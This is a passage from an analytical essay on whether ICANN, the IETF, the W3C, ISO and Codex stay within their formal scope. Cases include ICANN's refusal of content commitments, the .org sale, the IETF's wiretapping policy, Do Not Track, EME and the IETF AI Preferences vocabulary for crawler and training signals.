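The main way to enforce the bylaws from outside is the Independent Review Process, a form of arbitration. Any person, company or group can bring a case, but only if ICANN's Board or staff directly harmed it by breaching the bylaws or articles of incorporation. Under the 2016 rules, ICANN pays the arbitrators and the running costs, and each side normally pays its own lawyers, although a panel can make the loser pay if its case was frivolous or abusive.

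The process can be expensive even before lawyers' fees. In a dispute over the domain ending .web, which a panel decided in 2021, the arbitrators and administration cost about $1.2 million. ICANN also expects claimants to try to settle first. Under older rules, found in case papers published by ICANN (2022), a claimant who did not take part in those talks in good faith and then lost had to pay ICANN's reasonable fees.

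A panel can declare that ICANN broke its bylaws and recommend that ICANN suspend a decision while the case continues. Since 2016 the bylaws have treated a panel's decision as binding, and a court can enforce it. But the panel cannot award damages or replace a policy it has faulted with a new one.

ICANN's contracts for .org and .info used to cap the registries' price increases, generally at 10% a year. In 2019 ICANN renewed both contracts without the caps, although nearly all of the more than 3,000 public comments it had received opposed the change. The registrar Namecheap, which has to buy names from these registries to sell to its customers, began a case against ICANN in 2020.

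In December 2022 the panel found that ICANN had violated its bylaws, largely because it had made the decision out of public view. The panel did not restore the price caps, but recommended that the Board reconsider the question. A Board committee then considered an economic report, a letter from Namecheap and a supplementary report. ICANN's *Approved Resolutions* (2024), from a Board meeting that November, record the committee's recommendation that both contracts stay without price controls. The committee also wanted management to consider whether ICANN should explain its decisions and public comment process more clearly. Customers still had no price cap nearly five years after Namecheap went to arbitration.

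Namecheap's case fits none of the four outcomes for a scope limit. ICANN was giving up control over prices, which it said were not its job to regulate, and the panel objected to how it did so. The case is better evidence about remedies. If a panel finds that ICANN decided something badly, ICANN can decide again and reach the same result. A finding that ICANN has no power to impose a rule would be harder to get around, because registries could cite it when they refused to comply.

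### The dispute over new content commitments

The Board worried about that second kind of ruling when ICANN prepared to accept applications for more endings. A working group of ICANN's Generic Names Supporting Organization (GNSO), which makes policy for endings that don't belong to countries, wanted to let applicants offer "registry voluntary commitments", including promises to restrict content. The working group thought this was compatible with the bylaws as long as neither ICANN nor anyone under its control had to judge content.

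According to ICANN's *Preliminary Report* (2024) on the Board meeting that settled the matter, the Board had warned the working group that the bylaws might not allow such commitments. The working group did not change its recommendations, and the GNSO's council adopted them in February 2021. They stayed pending until October 2023, when the council clarified that any commitment must be "enforceable under the ICANN Bylaws and as a practicable matter". The Board accepted the recommendations on that basis and ordered a consultation on how to carry them out.

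The consultation began in December 2023. ICANN proposed that an outside monitor judge whether a registry had kept its promise, and that ICANN act only after the monitor found a breach. In one hypothetical example, the registry for a domain ending called .backyardchickens would promise to keep out content about roosters. The Board also told participants that accepting content commitments appeared to require amending the bylaws.

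Such an amendment is difficult by design. The mission is one of ICANN's Fundamental Bylaws, which the Board cannot change alone. Murphy, who covers the domain name industry, explains that the change also needs the consent of the Empowered Community, a body ICANN created in 2016 from five of its constituent groups. At least three of the five must approve, and no more than one may object. The procedure does work for uncontroversial changes. CADE's *ASO supports ICANN bylaw changes on IANA naming function reviews* (2026) reports that one of the five groups backed amendments to two other Fundamental Bylaws this July, about two months after the Board approved them.

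The groups that answered the consultation were divided on two questions:

| Group | Should ICANN's contracts include content commitments? | Should the bylaws change? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Registries and registrars | No | No |
| Non-Commercial Stakeholder Group | No | No, and it threatened a legal challenge to any weakening |
| Business and intellectual property constituencies | Yes | No, because the bylaws already allow it |
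| At-Large Advisory Committee, for ordinary internet users | Yes | Yes |
| Governmental Advisory Committee | It wanted enforceable commitments to remain available | Not without a consensus, which did not exist |

The registrars took the rooster example seriously. They pointed out that a farmer selling hens might want to show pictures of the roosters that fathered them, so somebody would have to decide whether to allow the pictures. They feared that ICANN would become a "content police".

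The intellectual property group made the best argument on the other side, distinguishing between ICANN imposing a rule and a registry volunteering one, and between punishing website owners and holding a registry to a contract it had signed. The first distinction is sound when a registry really does volunteer, but weaker when the registry makes its promise because a government has objected to its application. ICANN concedes in its guidebook that such commitments are "voluntary" mainly in name.

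This division made an amendment almost impossible. Several of the groups that wanted ICANN to have the power insisted that ICANN already had it, so they had no reason to campaign for an amendment. The groups for country domains and for internet numbers, which each had a say in the Empowered Community, declined to take part, even after the Board's chair wrote to them and extended the deadline.

On 8 June 2024, in Kigali, the Board resolved to exclude from the new contracts any registry commitments that restrict content. Fourteen members voted in favour, one abstained and one was unavailable. In its published reasons, ICANN went through the possible ways around its written limits one at a time.

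The Board acknowledged that the phrase "outside the express scope of Section 1.1(a)" was unclear, and chose the narrow reading. It thought it would be hard to show that broad restrictions on content were needed to keep the directory stable and secure. The exemption for older contracts would not help, because commitments written for one particular domain ending would differ materially from the 2016 form. The clause on public interest commitments would not help either, because ICANN may make agreements only in service of its mission.

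The idea of an outside monitor did not persuade the Board either. A monitor might establish the facts, but ICANN would still have put the restriction into the contract and would still enforce it. The Board compared this with US free speech law, which bars a government from getting private parties to carry out censorship it could not lawfully impose itself.

Two days later, Becky Burr, a director, gave governments a more practical reason. She said that if an independent review panel struck down one commitment, all the commitments in every registry's contract could be at risk (Murphy, *ICANN*, 2024). A defeat over content might therefore have upset contracts across the whole round, which helps to explain why the Board took the review process so seriously even though Namecheap's victory had achieved so little.

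The limit held even though ICANN's own policy council had recommended otherwise. The wording mattered because the Board could no longer treat content as an implicit part of a general mission. But the limit also had support that many written limits lack. Registries and registrars did not want ICANN policing their customers, a well-organised group was ready to sue, and the Board saw a chance to avoid having to judge disputes over content. It is hard to say whether the wording would have been enough if registries had wanted the commitments too, as many did in 2012.

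### The 2026 application round

ICANN accepted applications from 30 April to 12 August 2026 and received more than 1,600 (ICANN, 2026). The public can comment on them until 16 March 2027. The guidebook for this round puts the Board's decision into practice. ICANN will reject any proposed commitment that would require it to enforce a restriction on content, which the guidebook defines as "the substance of a message being delivered". It can still accept rules about who may register a name, or how and when content is delivered.

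A registry for doctors could therefore promise in its ICANN contract to admit only people with a medical licence, but it could not promise in that contract to remove bad medical advice. It could make that second promise in its own terms of use, or in a separate agreement with whoever had objected, but ICANN would not enforce it. This displaces content restrictions from the ICANN contract, but registries can still restrict content as much as before, and people who dislike a restriction will have to take it up with the registry.

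Governments have kept some leverage too. If ICANN recognises a commitment as the answer to the governments' formal advice against an application, the application can't proceed until ICANN approves that commitment. Suppose governments would accept a domain ending for medicines only if its registry made an enforceable promise to ban false claims about cures. ICANN could not accept that promise, because its limits keep it from regulating what websites say, so the application might fail unless governments agreed to another safeguard.

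The older content rules also remain. Every new contract will include the clause that requires registrars to prohibit piracy and counterfeiting, and a registry with an ending like .sucks will again have to publish a policy on cyberbullying. The Board defended these rules as government advice that ICANN had already accepted. The 2016 exemption may not protect them in new contracts, because it covers terms that do not vary materially from the old standard form, and the Board expected the new contracts to differ materially from that form. If the piracy clause is unchanged, ICANN can argue that the exemption still covers it, but nobody seems to have tested this yet.

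The line between content and eligibility is also untested. ICANN expects to evaluate most voluntary commitments shortly before it signs contracts, so the first hard cases will probably come in 2027 or later.

### The sale of .org

ICANN faced a different kind of pressure in November 2019, when the Internet Society, a nonprofit, agreed to sell the .org registry to Ethos Capital, a new private equity firm, for $1.135 billion. Under its contract with the registry, ICANN could approve or reject a change of control. Charities that used .org names feared higher prices and censorship and asked ICANN to stop the sale. Ethos offered binding limits on price increases and a council that could veto some policy changes. In April 2020, California's attorney general urged ICANN to refuse.

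The Board refused on 30 April, citing the $360 million of debt the registry would take on and its conversion from a nonprofit into a company answerable to investors. Ethos replied that ICANN had exceeded its role, which Ethos saw as only checking that a sale would not harm the registry's security, reliability or stability.

In the .org case, ICANN's written limits seem to have eroded rather than held, though it is a close call. Debt can threaten a registry's stability, and the contract did require ICANN's consent. But whether a charity or an investor should own .org is mostly a question about the public interest, and a narrow reading of ICANN's mission would leave that question to someone else. The Board could also rely on broader language in the same bylaws, which commit ICANN to act for the benefit of the internet community as a whole.

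No one with the means to object did so effectively. The seller and the buyer could have gone to arbitration or to court, but they dropped the deal. California's attorney general, who supervises nonprofits incorporated in the state, was perhaps the official best placed to hold ICANN to a narrow purpose, but he had asked it to take the wider view.

### Ukraine's request

On 28 February 2022, four days after Russia's full-scale invasion, Ukraine's government asked ICANN to revoke Russia's country domains, including .ru, and to shut down the root servers in Russia. It hoped to hinder Russian propaganda. If ICANN had removed .ru from the master list, about five million names, including those of Russian hospitals and opposition groups, would gradually have stopped working for most of the world.

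The limit held despite intense moral pressure. Göran Marby, then ICANN's chief executive, refused the request within days, saying that ICANN had to remain neutral and that its mission did not extend to punishing countries or imposing sanctions.

The mission clause gave Marby a principled reason to refuse, but ICANN also had strong practical ones. Country domains depend largely on national authority, so ICANN had no contract clause to invoke. If it had agreed, other governments would have learned that ICANN might one day remove them too, and some would probably have started building a rival directory. With .org, by contrast, ICANN already had a right to approve the sale, and its refusal disappointed hardly anyone except the two parties.

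Others then did some of what Ukraine wanted. The European Union banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, and internet providers in its member states blocked their websites. Namecheap, which has many employees in Ukraine, told its customers in Russia to move their domains elsewhere. These organisations were arguably the right ones to act, because their measures were narrower than cutting off a country and they could answer for them more directly.

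### Demands to act on DNS abuse

Pressure over "DNS abuse" has been slower and may prove more important. The standard definition covers malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers), phishing, pharming (secretly redirecting people to fake sites), and spam used to deliver any of the others. Registries and registrars voted in late 2023 to change their contracts with ICANN. Since April 2024 they have had to act when they have good evidence that someone is using a domain name for one of these purposes. Earlier contracts required registrars to investigate complaints but specified much less about what they had to do next.

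The definition is limited to harms that security engineers recognise and can often establish without judging an opinion. It excludes most disputes about content, such as piracy, hate speech and false news, but it still has to cover some content, because a phishing page works by looking like a bank's website. Suspending domain names used for these harms fits ICANN's task of keeping the directory secure much better than judging bad medical advice would.

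This limit has also held so far, even though ICANN's enforcement has grown. The companies that would bear the cost helped write the definition and had reason to keep it short. They may also have preferred a duty they could help draft over one a government might impose.

The demands have continued. In July 2026 CircleID's *Momentum Builds as the New gTLD Application Window Enters Its Final Weeks* reported that ICANN now states duties on abuse more clearly than in earlier rounds, and that applicants for new domain endings must show they understand them. By March 2026 the GNSO also had a draft charter and project plan for a new policy process on abuse. That process could stay limited to security, for instance by requiring a registrar to check a customer's other domain names after finding one used for phishing.

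A fake online shop would be a harder case. If it steals card numbers, it is close to phishing, but if it only sells counterfeit shoes, someone has to judge whether the goods are genuine. Trademark owners would have good reason to call both abuse. They could get counterfeit sellers included by widening the definition of abuse, without changing the bylaws' ban on regulating content. Anyone checking whether the limit still holds will therefore have to watch the definition as well as the bylaws.

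## Do consensus and voluntary adoption keep a body within its scope?

ICANN's users can hardly leave it, but anyone can ignore a standard from the IETF or from the W3C, which writes standards for web pages and browsers. Defenders of narrow mandates see two safeguards in such bodies. Participants can withhold their agreement from a proposal they think is out of scope, and companies can refuse to adopt the result if the body goes ahead anyway. Both safeguards are real, but participants have less of a veto than the word "consensus" suggests, and companies can also use their freedom over adoption to press a body to widen its scope.

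### How a charter sets the scope

Both bodies do most of their work in groups, and each group has a charter that lists what it will produce and sometimes what it will not. At the IETF, the Internet Engineering Steering Group approves the charter. Its members, the area directors, each supervise the groups in one field. The IETF's rules for working groups, in RFC 2418 (1998), describe the charter as a contract between the group and the IETF. (RFCs are the numbered series in which the IETF publishes its documents.)

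An engineer who thinks a proposal is out of scope raises it in the group, usually on its public mailing list, and the chairs judge whether the group has reached rough consensus. An engineer who disagrees with the chairs has two months to appeal to the area director, then can appeal to the steering group and finally to the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on the internet's overall design. The steering group also votes on each proposed standard, and one member can hold up a draft until their objection is addressed. But the steering group can also amend the charter, so an objection may fail even if it is correct under the current wording.

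At the IETF, as at ISO and IEC, a group can proceed despite a sustained objection. Pete Resnick explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (RFC 7282, 2014) that the group must address an objection but need not accommodate it. Five supporters could in principle have rough consensus against a hundred opponents, if the hundred raised only objections the group had already answered. This stops a company from winning by filling the room with its staff. The approach works less well for objections about scope. Engineers can test whether a protocol will fail, but not whether a subject belongs to a legislature, so the chairs have to use their judgement.

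At the W3C, member organisations review a proposed charter and may file formal objections. Until 2023 the director, Tim Berners-Lee, ruled on these objections, and a council now does. Members have a financial reason to read the scope closely, because companies that join a group promise free licences to the patents needed to implement its standards, and a wider scope can mean licensing more patents for free. Their lawyers are a useful check on some kinds of mission creep, but they have no particular reason to object when a group takes on a political question that involves no patents.

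### The refusal to design for wiretapping

In 1999 an IETF group was writing a protocol to connect the parts of a telephone switch, and some participants asked whether it should include a way to tap calls. Since 1994, US law had required telephone companies to make tapping possible. Telephone standards bodies were already writing features for it, but the IETF had never done so. Its leaders opened a mailing list, which nearly 500 people joined, then put the question to a general meeting in Washington. Few people spoke strongly for the features and many spoke against them, but a sizeable part of the audience abstained in the show of hands.

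The Architecture Board and the steering group announced the answer in RFC 2804, *IETF Policy on Wiretapping* (2000). The IETF would not consider requirements for wiretapping when it wrote its standards. They gave several reasons:

- Laws on wiretapping differ between countries, so a body whose standards apply everywhere is the wrong place to design for them.
- Wiretapping features make a protocol more complicated, which tends to make it less secure, and someone has to protect the access point from intruders.
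- Police can already tap much unencrypted traffic with existing equipment. If the people communicating encrypt their messages properly, the IETF saw no engineering solution that would let police read them.

The IETF declined to take a moral position on wiretapping. Its participants did not agree on whether the practice was right, and the IETF had no way to tell a justified wiretap from an unjustified one.

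This comes close to the ideal of a technical body that stays within its scope, and later events supported the security argument. In 2004 and 2005, intruders used the interception software built into Vodafone Greece's switches to tap about a hundred phones, including the prime minister's.

The policy had very little formal power behind it. RFC 2804 is an informational document, and no outsider could have sued if a group had ignored it. The policy has held mainly because participants cite the document and enough of their colleagues agree.

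Police still had interception standards because the telephony bodies continued to write them. In 2004 ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, published a specification for handing intercepted internet traffic to the authorities. Cisco engineers described their own interception design in RFC 3924 the same year. That was consistent with the policy, because the IETF wanted such designs to be open to inspection even though it would not standardise them. The IETF's refusal displaced the work to other bodies, although they were mostly continuing what they had already begun.

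### Pervasive monitoring as an attack

In 2013 Edward Snowden revealed how much internet traffic the US National Security Agency and its partners were collecting. The IETF responded with *Pervasive Monitoring Is an Attack* (RFC 7258, 2014), by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig. It calls widespread surveillance a technical attack that IETF protocols should mitigate where possible. A group must be able to explain, if asked, how it has taken such surveillance into account, but it need not make networks unmanageable to prevent surveillance.

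Farrell and Tschofenig use "attack" in a special sense, to mean behaviour that defeats the intentions of the people communicating and that they haven't agreed to, whatever the watcher's motive. A protocol can't distinguish an intelligence agency from an advertiser or a criminal who collects the same data in the same way, so if engineers weaken it for one, they weaken it for all of them.

There is a good case that this stayed within the IETF's technical scope. IETF engineers had treated eavesdropping as a threat for years before Snowden, and designing encryption to resist it is ordinary protocol work. The argument about motive is also a factual claim, and it seems right.

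The definition still contains a political choice, because what counts as an attack depends on the wishes of the people communicating. A government that believes its surveillance is lawful would say that those wishes should sometimes be overridden. In 2000 the IETF said it could not judge such claims and left a feature out. In 2014 it told its engineers to design against the surveillance even if a government claimed it was lawful. The IETF adopted the document openly as a Best Current Practice, after a call for comments from the whole community, so the change is better described as a modest redrawing of scope through a definition than as erosion.

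Consensus did not prevent this change, because most participants wanted it. A consensus rule protects the interests of people who turn up and can argue their case. A government agency could send staff to the IETF, but they could hardly have asked in public for protocols that made spying easier.

The new policy soon came under pressure from business. Banks and other companies wanted to keep decrypting traffic inside their own data centres, but the IETF was removing the method they used from TLS 1.3, the new version of the protocol that protects most web traffic. They proposed an option that would let them continue. Opponents said it would make wiretapping easier elsewhere, and at a meeting in London in March 2018 the group could not agree to take up the work. The IETF left its protocol unchanged, but ETSI published a variant with the feature that autumn, so the companies got their standard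 from another body.

### Do Not Track

A browser can send a signal with each page request to tell the site that the user does not want to be tracked. The signal does not block tracking, so it works only if sites know what compliance requires and choose to comply. In 2011, after the US Federal Trade Commission had endorsed the idea, the W3C formed a group of browser makers, advertisers, privacy advocates and others to standardise the signal.

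The charter called for one specification of the signal and another of what it meant and how sites should comply. The W3C had included a policy question in the charter, so the group could address it without stretching its mandate.

The group made progress on the signal but not on what a site had to do in response. Advertisers were willing to stop using people's browsing history to target advertisements, but wanted to keep collecting it for purposes such as market research. Privacy advocates thought that collecting it was itself tracking. In May 2012, Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the signal by default. Advertisers objected that a default did not express anybody's choice. Roy Fielding, who was editing the signal's specification, wrote a patch that made Apache, a widely used web server, ignore the signal from that browser.

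In July 2013 the chairs rejected the advertising industry's proposed text. Jonathan Mayer, a Stanford researcher and one of the group's best-known advocates, resigned at the end of that month, and the Digital Advertising Alliance, a trade group, left in September. The remaining members eventually defined tracking roughly as collecting data about a person's activity across contexts that different parties control, and keeping, using or sharing that data outside the context it came from. This definition still let a company record everything people did on its own sites, which suited companies that owned popular sites. Too few companies adopted the specifications, and the W3C closed the group in January 2019.

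Consensus and voluntary adoption both kept the W3C from imposing a privacy policy on anyone, because participants withheld agreement and sites ignored the signal. But a consensus rule is neutral only if participants are equally happy with what happens when they fail to agree. Here the tracking continued in the meantime, so deadlock gave the advertisers most of what they wanted.

Lawmakers then took up the disputed question. In 2020 a coalition of publishers, technology companies and researchers launched Global Privacy Control, a similar signal that asks a site not to sell or share the user's data. California had already passed a privacy law that gave people the right to make that request, so the signal's designers did not have to negotiate with advertisers over how sites should respond.

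### Encrypted Media Extensions

Film companies want to stop people from copying the videos they stream, and for years browsers relied on separate plug-ins for this. In 2012 engineers from Google, Microsoft and Netflix proposed Encrypted Media Extensions (EME), an interface through which a web page can use a decryption module in the browser to unlock a video. The specification covers the interface but not the design of the commercial modules. The W3C could therefore say that it was not standardising copy protection itself, though the interface has little other use.

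The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for civil liberties online, formally objected in 2013 to a draft charter that covered this work because it thought restricting what people could do with their own browsers was contrary to the W3C's purpose. Berners-Lee alone settled the scope dispute, four years before the standard was finished, by ruling that playing protected content was in scope. He argued that film companies would protect their videos anyway, and that it was better for people to watch them in a browser than in separate applications.

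The EFF then sought a compromise. In some countries, including the United States, breaking copy protection can be illegal even for a lawful purpose, such as finding security flaws. The EFF asked W3C members to promise not to use these laws against people who were otherwise acting lawfully. The members did not agree on this, and the W3C would not make the promise a condition of publication.

After Berners-Lee approved the standard in July 2017, the EFF gathered enough support to force a member vote, the first such appeal in the W3C's history. Of the 185 members that voted, 108 supported publication, 57 opposed it and 20 abstained. The W3C published the standard on 18 September, and the EFF resigned the same day.

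Almost a third of the voters were opposed, so this is hard to describe as consensus. The W3C had redrawn the scope openly in 2013, and a majority later confirmed the result. Voluntary adoption had also worked against the objectors. The main browsers already supported EME by 2017, so refusing to publish it would have had little effect on the web and might have reduced the W3C's influence over the interface. Google and Microsoft could credibly threaten to do the work elsewhere because they made the browsers. The EFF could only leave, and its departure did not change the standard.

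### What the AI Preferences group may decide

Many website owners use a file called robots.txt to ask automated crawlers to stay away from some or all of their pages. The file was not designed to allow crawling for some purposes and not others. A newspaper, for example, may want a search engine to list its articles but not want an AI company to train a model on them.

In January 2025 the IETF set up the AI Preferences group to give websites a way to state their preferences about how AI uses their content. Mark Nottingham, who chairs the group with Suresh Krishnan, writes in *IETF setting standards for AI preferences* (2025) that the IETF takes no position on the legal questions.

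The charter, reproduced in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, calls for a vocabulary of preferences, ways to attach them to content, and a method for reconciling preferences that conflict. It puts four things out of scope:

- "Technical enforcement of preferences"
- protocols that websites could use to check who a crawler is or to give it permission to enter
- registries that record what people want done with their content
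- audits of AI training, and other ways to make it more transparent

According to the IETF's *AI Preferences* (2024), two members of the steering group blocked the charter in December 2024 and withdrew their objections after it was changed. One of them, Éric Vyncke, had also asked what "deployment, use" meant in the phrase "AI model development, deployment, and use". The phrase stayed in the charter, and much of the later trouble has been about "use".

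The exclusions keep the group from building a system that blocks crawlers or checks what companies have trained on. Some of them, like many exclusions at ISO and IEC, leave the subject to other engineers, and the IETF has since given crawler authentication to a separate group. But the exclusions don't prevent the group from deciding which uses of content a publisher can object to separately. That decision affects what publishers can bargain over, what search engines can do by default, and whether a library has to worry about a preference signal.

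### The dispute over "automated processing"

The group seemed close to finishing in the summer of 2025. Open Future (2026), the organisation of one of the vocabulary's two editors, recalls that a design meeting in London ended near consensus, though the discussion of AI inference (the use of a trained model) had been rushed. The group could not reconcile two positions on inference, and the editors kept a broad category for it in the draft.

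In September the chairs asked whether the drafts were ready to leave the group, and several participants raised fundamental objections. In the IETF's *Enabling Publishers to Express Preferences for AI Crawlers* (2025), the chairs say they were most impressed by the objection that AI is a technique, so asking people not to use it on a page is a little like asking them not to use the programming language Python. Search engines use AI throughout their work, and a publisher who refused "AI" might disappear from search results. The chairs therefore proposed defining preferences by purpose, such as training a model or presenting search results.

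The same drafts contained a top-level category called "automated processing", which covered much more than AI. Lila Bailey of the Internet Archive, a digital library, wrote that this breadth put the category outside the charter, and asked how the chairs justified it. Krishnan (2025) replied, without ruling on the question, that the group could explore a tighter definition or drop the category if it reached consensus, and invited her to propose text.

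The editors had changed an earlier category, text and data mining, into automated processing without first discussing the term on the mailing list. Jo Levy, a lawyer on the list, complained that the process was backwards if editors could insert text without consensus and then require consensus to remove it. Keller (2025), one of the editors, had earlier acknowledged that labelling the category "bots" was an editorial decision. Krishnan replied to Levy that nobody was claiming consensus for the text, and that the group would have to resolve the matter before the drafts could progress. Nottingham added that neither an objection nor a vote was enough to settle an issue, because the IETF settles issues "through discourse and understanding".

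The group took up the category in Montreal that November. The IETF's *Session Summary* (2025), an AI-generated account that does not replace the official minutes, reports concerns that the category would cover screen readers, captioning and other tools for disabled people. Supporters wanted a catch-all so that website owners would not have to anticipate every future use. One also argued that policymakers wanted such a category, so another group would define it if this one did not. This is the usual argument for mission creep, and it may well be true. The participants did not reach consensus, and the editors removed the category.

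Bailey therefore got the result she wanted without anyone deciding whether she was right about the charter. The chairs treated scope as another matter to negotiate. This worked because enough people disliked the category for other reasons. If the publishers, AI companies and search engines had all found it convenient, an objection based only on the charter might have achieved much less.

### What the categories would mean for a website

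The editors have since changed the vocabulary several times.

| Draft | Categories |
| --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Automated processing, foundation model production, AI output, search |
| December 2025 | Foundation model production, search |
| August 2026 | AI model training, search |
| September 2026 | AI training, AI use, search |

The September 2026 draft of *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) shows how much depends on the definitions. A recipe blogger could allow search but disallow training and AI use. A search engine could then display the recipe's title, a short excerpt and a link. It could also train an AI model on the recipe if it used the model only for search, because the search category overrides the other two. It could not use the recipe to write a summary. An AI company that respected the signal would not train a chatbot on the recipe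 or fetch it to answer a user's question.

But if a reader pasted the blogger's recipe into the chatbot, the preference would not apply, because "AI use" excludes material the user provides directly. The editors have not settled what happens if the reader pastes only a link. The blogger may see little difference, since in either case the chatbot delivers the recipe and the reader doesn't visit the blog. An AI company might see a rule against following a user's link as a rule about what people may do with their own software.

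The draft also has a rule for conflicting signals, which favours whoever wants more restriction. If a photographer's file disallows training and the newspaper that publishes the picture allows it, training is disallowed.

The category for AI use is the hardest to settle because so much money depends on it. In the IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026), participants who wanted the category said that AI systems that fetch pages to answer questions were replacing traditional search traffic and sending small publishers fewer visitors. Another participant thought that controlling how people use information after publication conflicted with the bargain behind the open web. Engineers can define "fetch" precisely, but that definition doesn't settle who should benefit from a published page.

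The definition of "training" has also changed. In April a poll of those in the room favoured a broad definition that covered AI models in general. Participants had worried that a narrow definition would let a company train a model for some other purpose and later use it to generate text, and that a broad one would include spam filters. By August the draft covered only models that generate content.

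### Keeping legal questions out

The group has been stricter about the legal effect of a preference. In the December 2025 draft, Keller and Thomson listed priorities that could justify ignoring a preference, including free expression, research, preservation and accessibility. Libraries and universities liked the list because their lawyers are cautious, but in April one participant objected that writing such exceptions exceeded the charter. When someone proposed that a website's terms of use should prevail over its preferences "as a matter of law", the reply was that the IETF had no mandate to rank legal documents.

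Both proposals were gone by August. The draft now leaves the question of whether anyone should follow a preference "outside the scope of this specification". Nottingham had told participants in March that the group was "not a legal framework - just a preferences framework". The scope limit has held here, partly because people on both sides of the copyright dispute could use the charter to reject the sentence the other side wanted.

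Nobody can tell from the standard what effect a preference will have. That makes it easier for rivals to agree on the text, but it also leaves the group, much like Do Not Track, with a signal whose consequences other people will decide. Some participants in Montreal thought the categories were fairly harmless because companies could ignore a preference. Others expected the European Commission to treat an IETF standard as binding, which Keller disputed. If companies do come to feel bound, mistakes in the definitions will matter much more.

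### Missed deadlines and no new charter

The charter originally called for finished specifications by the end of August 2025. In September 2025 the IETF moved the deadline for both documents to August 2026, but the group missed that deadline too. The vocabulary that its editors posted on 14 September 2026 carries a warning that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS of the Working Group either in whole or part".

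The IETF's records list no new charter between the original approval in January 2025 and the summer of 2026, and no subject line on the IETF mailing list mentioned one between late August and early November. The group met online in October and planned sessions in San Francisco for November. On 6 November Nottingham polled participants about meeting again in February 2027. One participant was still asking on the mailing list in October why the draft protected AI use on a user's behalf without the publisher's consent.

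The consensus rule has so far kept the group from adopting a vocabulary that a large part of it considers overreaching. It has also left publishers without the signal that the IETF set out to give them. This is harder on bloggers who are losing readers than on companies that already have the content. Two outside schemes, RSL and Content Signals, already include a category for AI input that their designers intend to be compatible with the IETF's work. If enough websites and AI companies adopt one of them first, the IETF may have to choose between standardizing someone else's definition and publishing one that few people use.

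## What happens when law gives a voluntary standard force?

The IETF wrote the robots.txt specification for voluntary use. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that sign it promise that their crawlers will obey robots.txt as the IETF specifies it. The promise also covers later versions that the IETF shows to be workable, so IETF engineers who revise the specification may change what a company has promised a regulator.

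A law can make a standard harder to ignore without changing its wording. Suppose an association of climbing gyms advises its members to replace their ropes every five years. One owner thinks eight years is safe, so she ignores the advice and never goes to the association's meetings. Then the legislature tells courts to presume that a gym is safe if it follows the advice. She may still keep her ropes for eight years, but after an accident she will have to prove that they were sound. She now has a reason to attend the meetings, and so do the rope makers, who would prefer three years. Some of the newcomers will argue that the association should not set a figure at all.

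### The certificates ISO did not want

ISO tried to prevent this kind of use when it published ISO 26000, its guidance on social responsibility, on 1 November 2010. ANSI's *It's crystal clear. No certification to ISO 26000 guidance standard* (2010) quotes the scope clause, under which the document is "not intended or appropriate for certification purposes or regulatory or contractual use". In the same clause, ISO asks that nobody treat ISO 26000 as an international standard under the rules of the World Trade Organization (WTO). ISO has little power to enforce these limits because they restrict what other people do with the text.

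Independent certifiers, not ISO, certify companies, and national accreditation bodies vouch for the better certifiers. In November 2010, the accreditation bodies' international association resolved that there would be no accredited certification to ISO 26000, and asked its members to report misuse to ISO. Certifiers could still issue ISO 26000 certificates without accreditation.

Some certifiers had offered ISO 26000 certification before the text was final. Reuters Events' *Rogue certification of the new sustainabilty standards* reports that a Hong Kong firm "awarded" certificates to Chinese companies and listed them on its website. ISO asked a Swiss firm to stop, and one certifier withdrew its offer. ISO would not say how many it had caught. Paul Hohnen, who had taken part in the negotiations, thought ISO could police a handful of cases but not thousands. He also feared that national standards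 bodies would write a "son of ISO 26000" that companies could certify against.

Denmark's standards body wrote a standard that builds on ISO 26000 but adds requirements an auditor can check, according to *Some thoughts on the characteristics of social responsibility*. Certifiers still sell certificates for ISO 26000 itself, and SIS Certifications advertises one in *ISO 26000 certification*. ISO now tells people who doubt a certificate to complain to whoever issued it, according to its *Making a complaint about a claim of certification*. That is sensible when an accredited certifier has made a mistake, but not much use when the certifier should not have sold the certificate at all.

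ISO kept its limit and other organisations issued the certificates, so this is a case of displacement. The displacement probably did little harm because no law required the certificates, so a company that saw through them could ignore them.

### Food standards after 1995

The Codex Alimentarius Commission, which two UN agencies run jointly, has set international food standards since 1963. Countries may ignore them, but the WTO's *Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures*, in force since 1995, presumes that a country's food safety rule is lawful if it conforms to an international standard, and it names Codex as a source of such standards. A country may set a stricter rule, but it has to be ready to justify the rule with a scientific risk assessment.

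The Codex Alimentarius Commission welcomed this "new role" in the report of its 1995 session. At the same session, members fought over residue limits for five growth hormones given to cattle. The exporting countries wanted to decide on the scientific evidence available, while the European countries wanted to wait for a conference later that year. The European countries lost a vote to adjourn by 31 to 28, and Codex then adopted the limits by 33 votes to 29 in a secret ballot. The quarrel was older than the WTO agreement, since members had voted down limits for such hormones in 1991, but the agreement made the outcome matter more. In 1998 the WTO's appeal judges said that no country has to conform to Codex standards, but they ruled against Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef because it was not based on a proper risk assessment. The United States and Canada retaliated with tariffs on European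 goods.

The 1995 session also adopted the Codex Alimentarius Commission's four *Statements of Principle Concerning the Role of Science*, over European opposition. They base every standard on sound scientific analysis, but also allow Codex to consider "other legitimate factors" relevant to consumers' health and fair practices in the food trade. If members agree on how much health protection is needed but disagree about other matters, those who dislike a standard may decline to accept it without blocking it.

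One of Codex's criteria for using the other factors allows only those that members can accept worldwide, or within a region for a regional standard. This excludes almost every factor that matters in a dispute, since a factor that every country accepts will rarely cause a deadlock.

### Ractopamine

Ractopamine is a drug that keeps pigs lean. The expert committee that advises Codex set a safe daily intake and estimated that people would consume about half that amount. The dispute was partly about whether that assessment was right. China worried about residues in lungs and other organs, which its people eat more often. According to Food Safety News' *Codex votes 69-67 to advance ractopamine limits for beef and pork*, the EU's own food agency strongly criticised the data in 2009. The expert committee's secretariat replied that the agency had reviewed the published evaluation without going back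 to the raw data.

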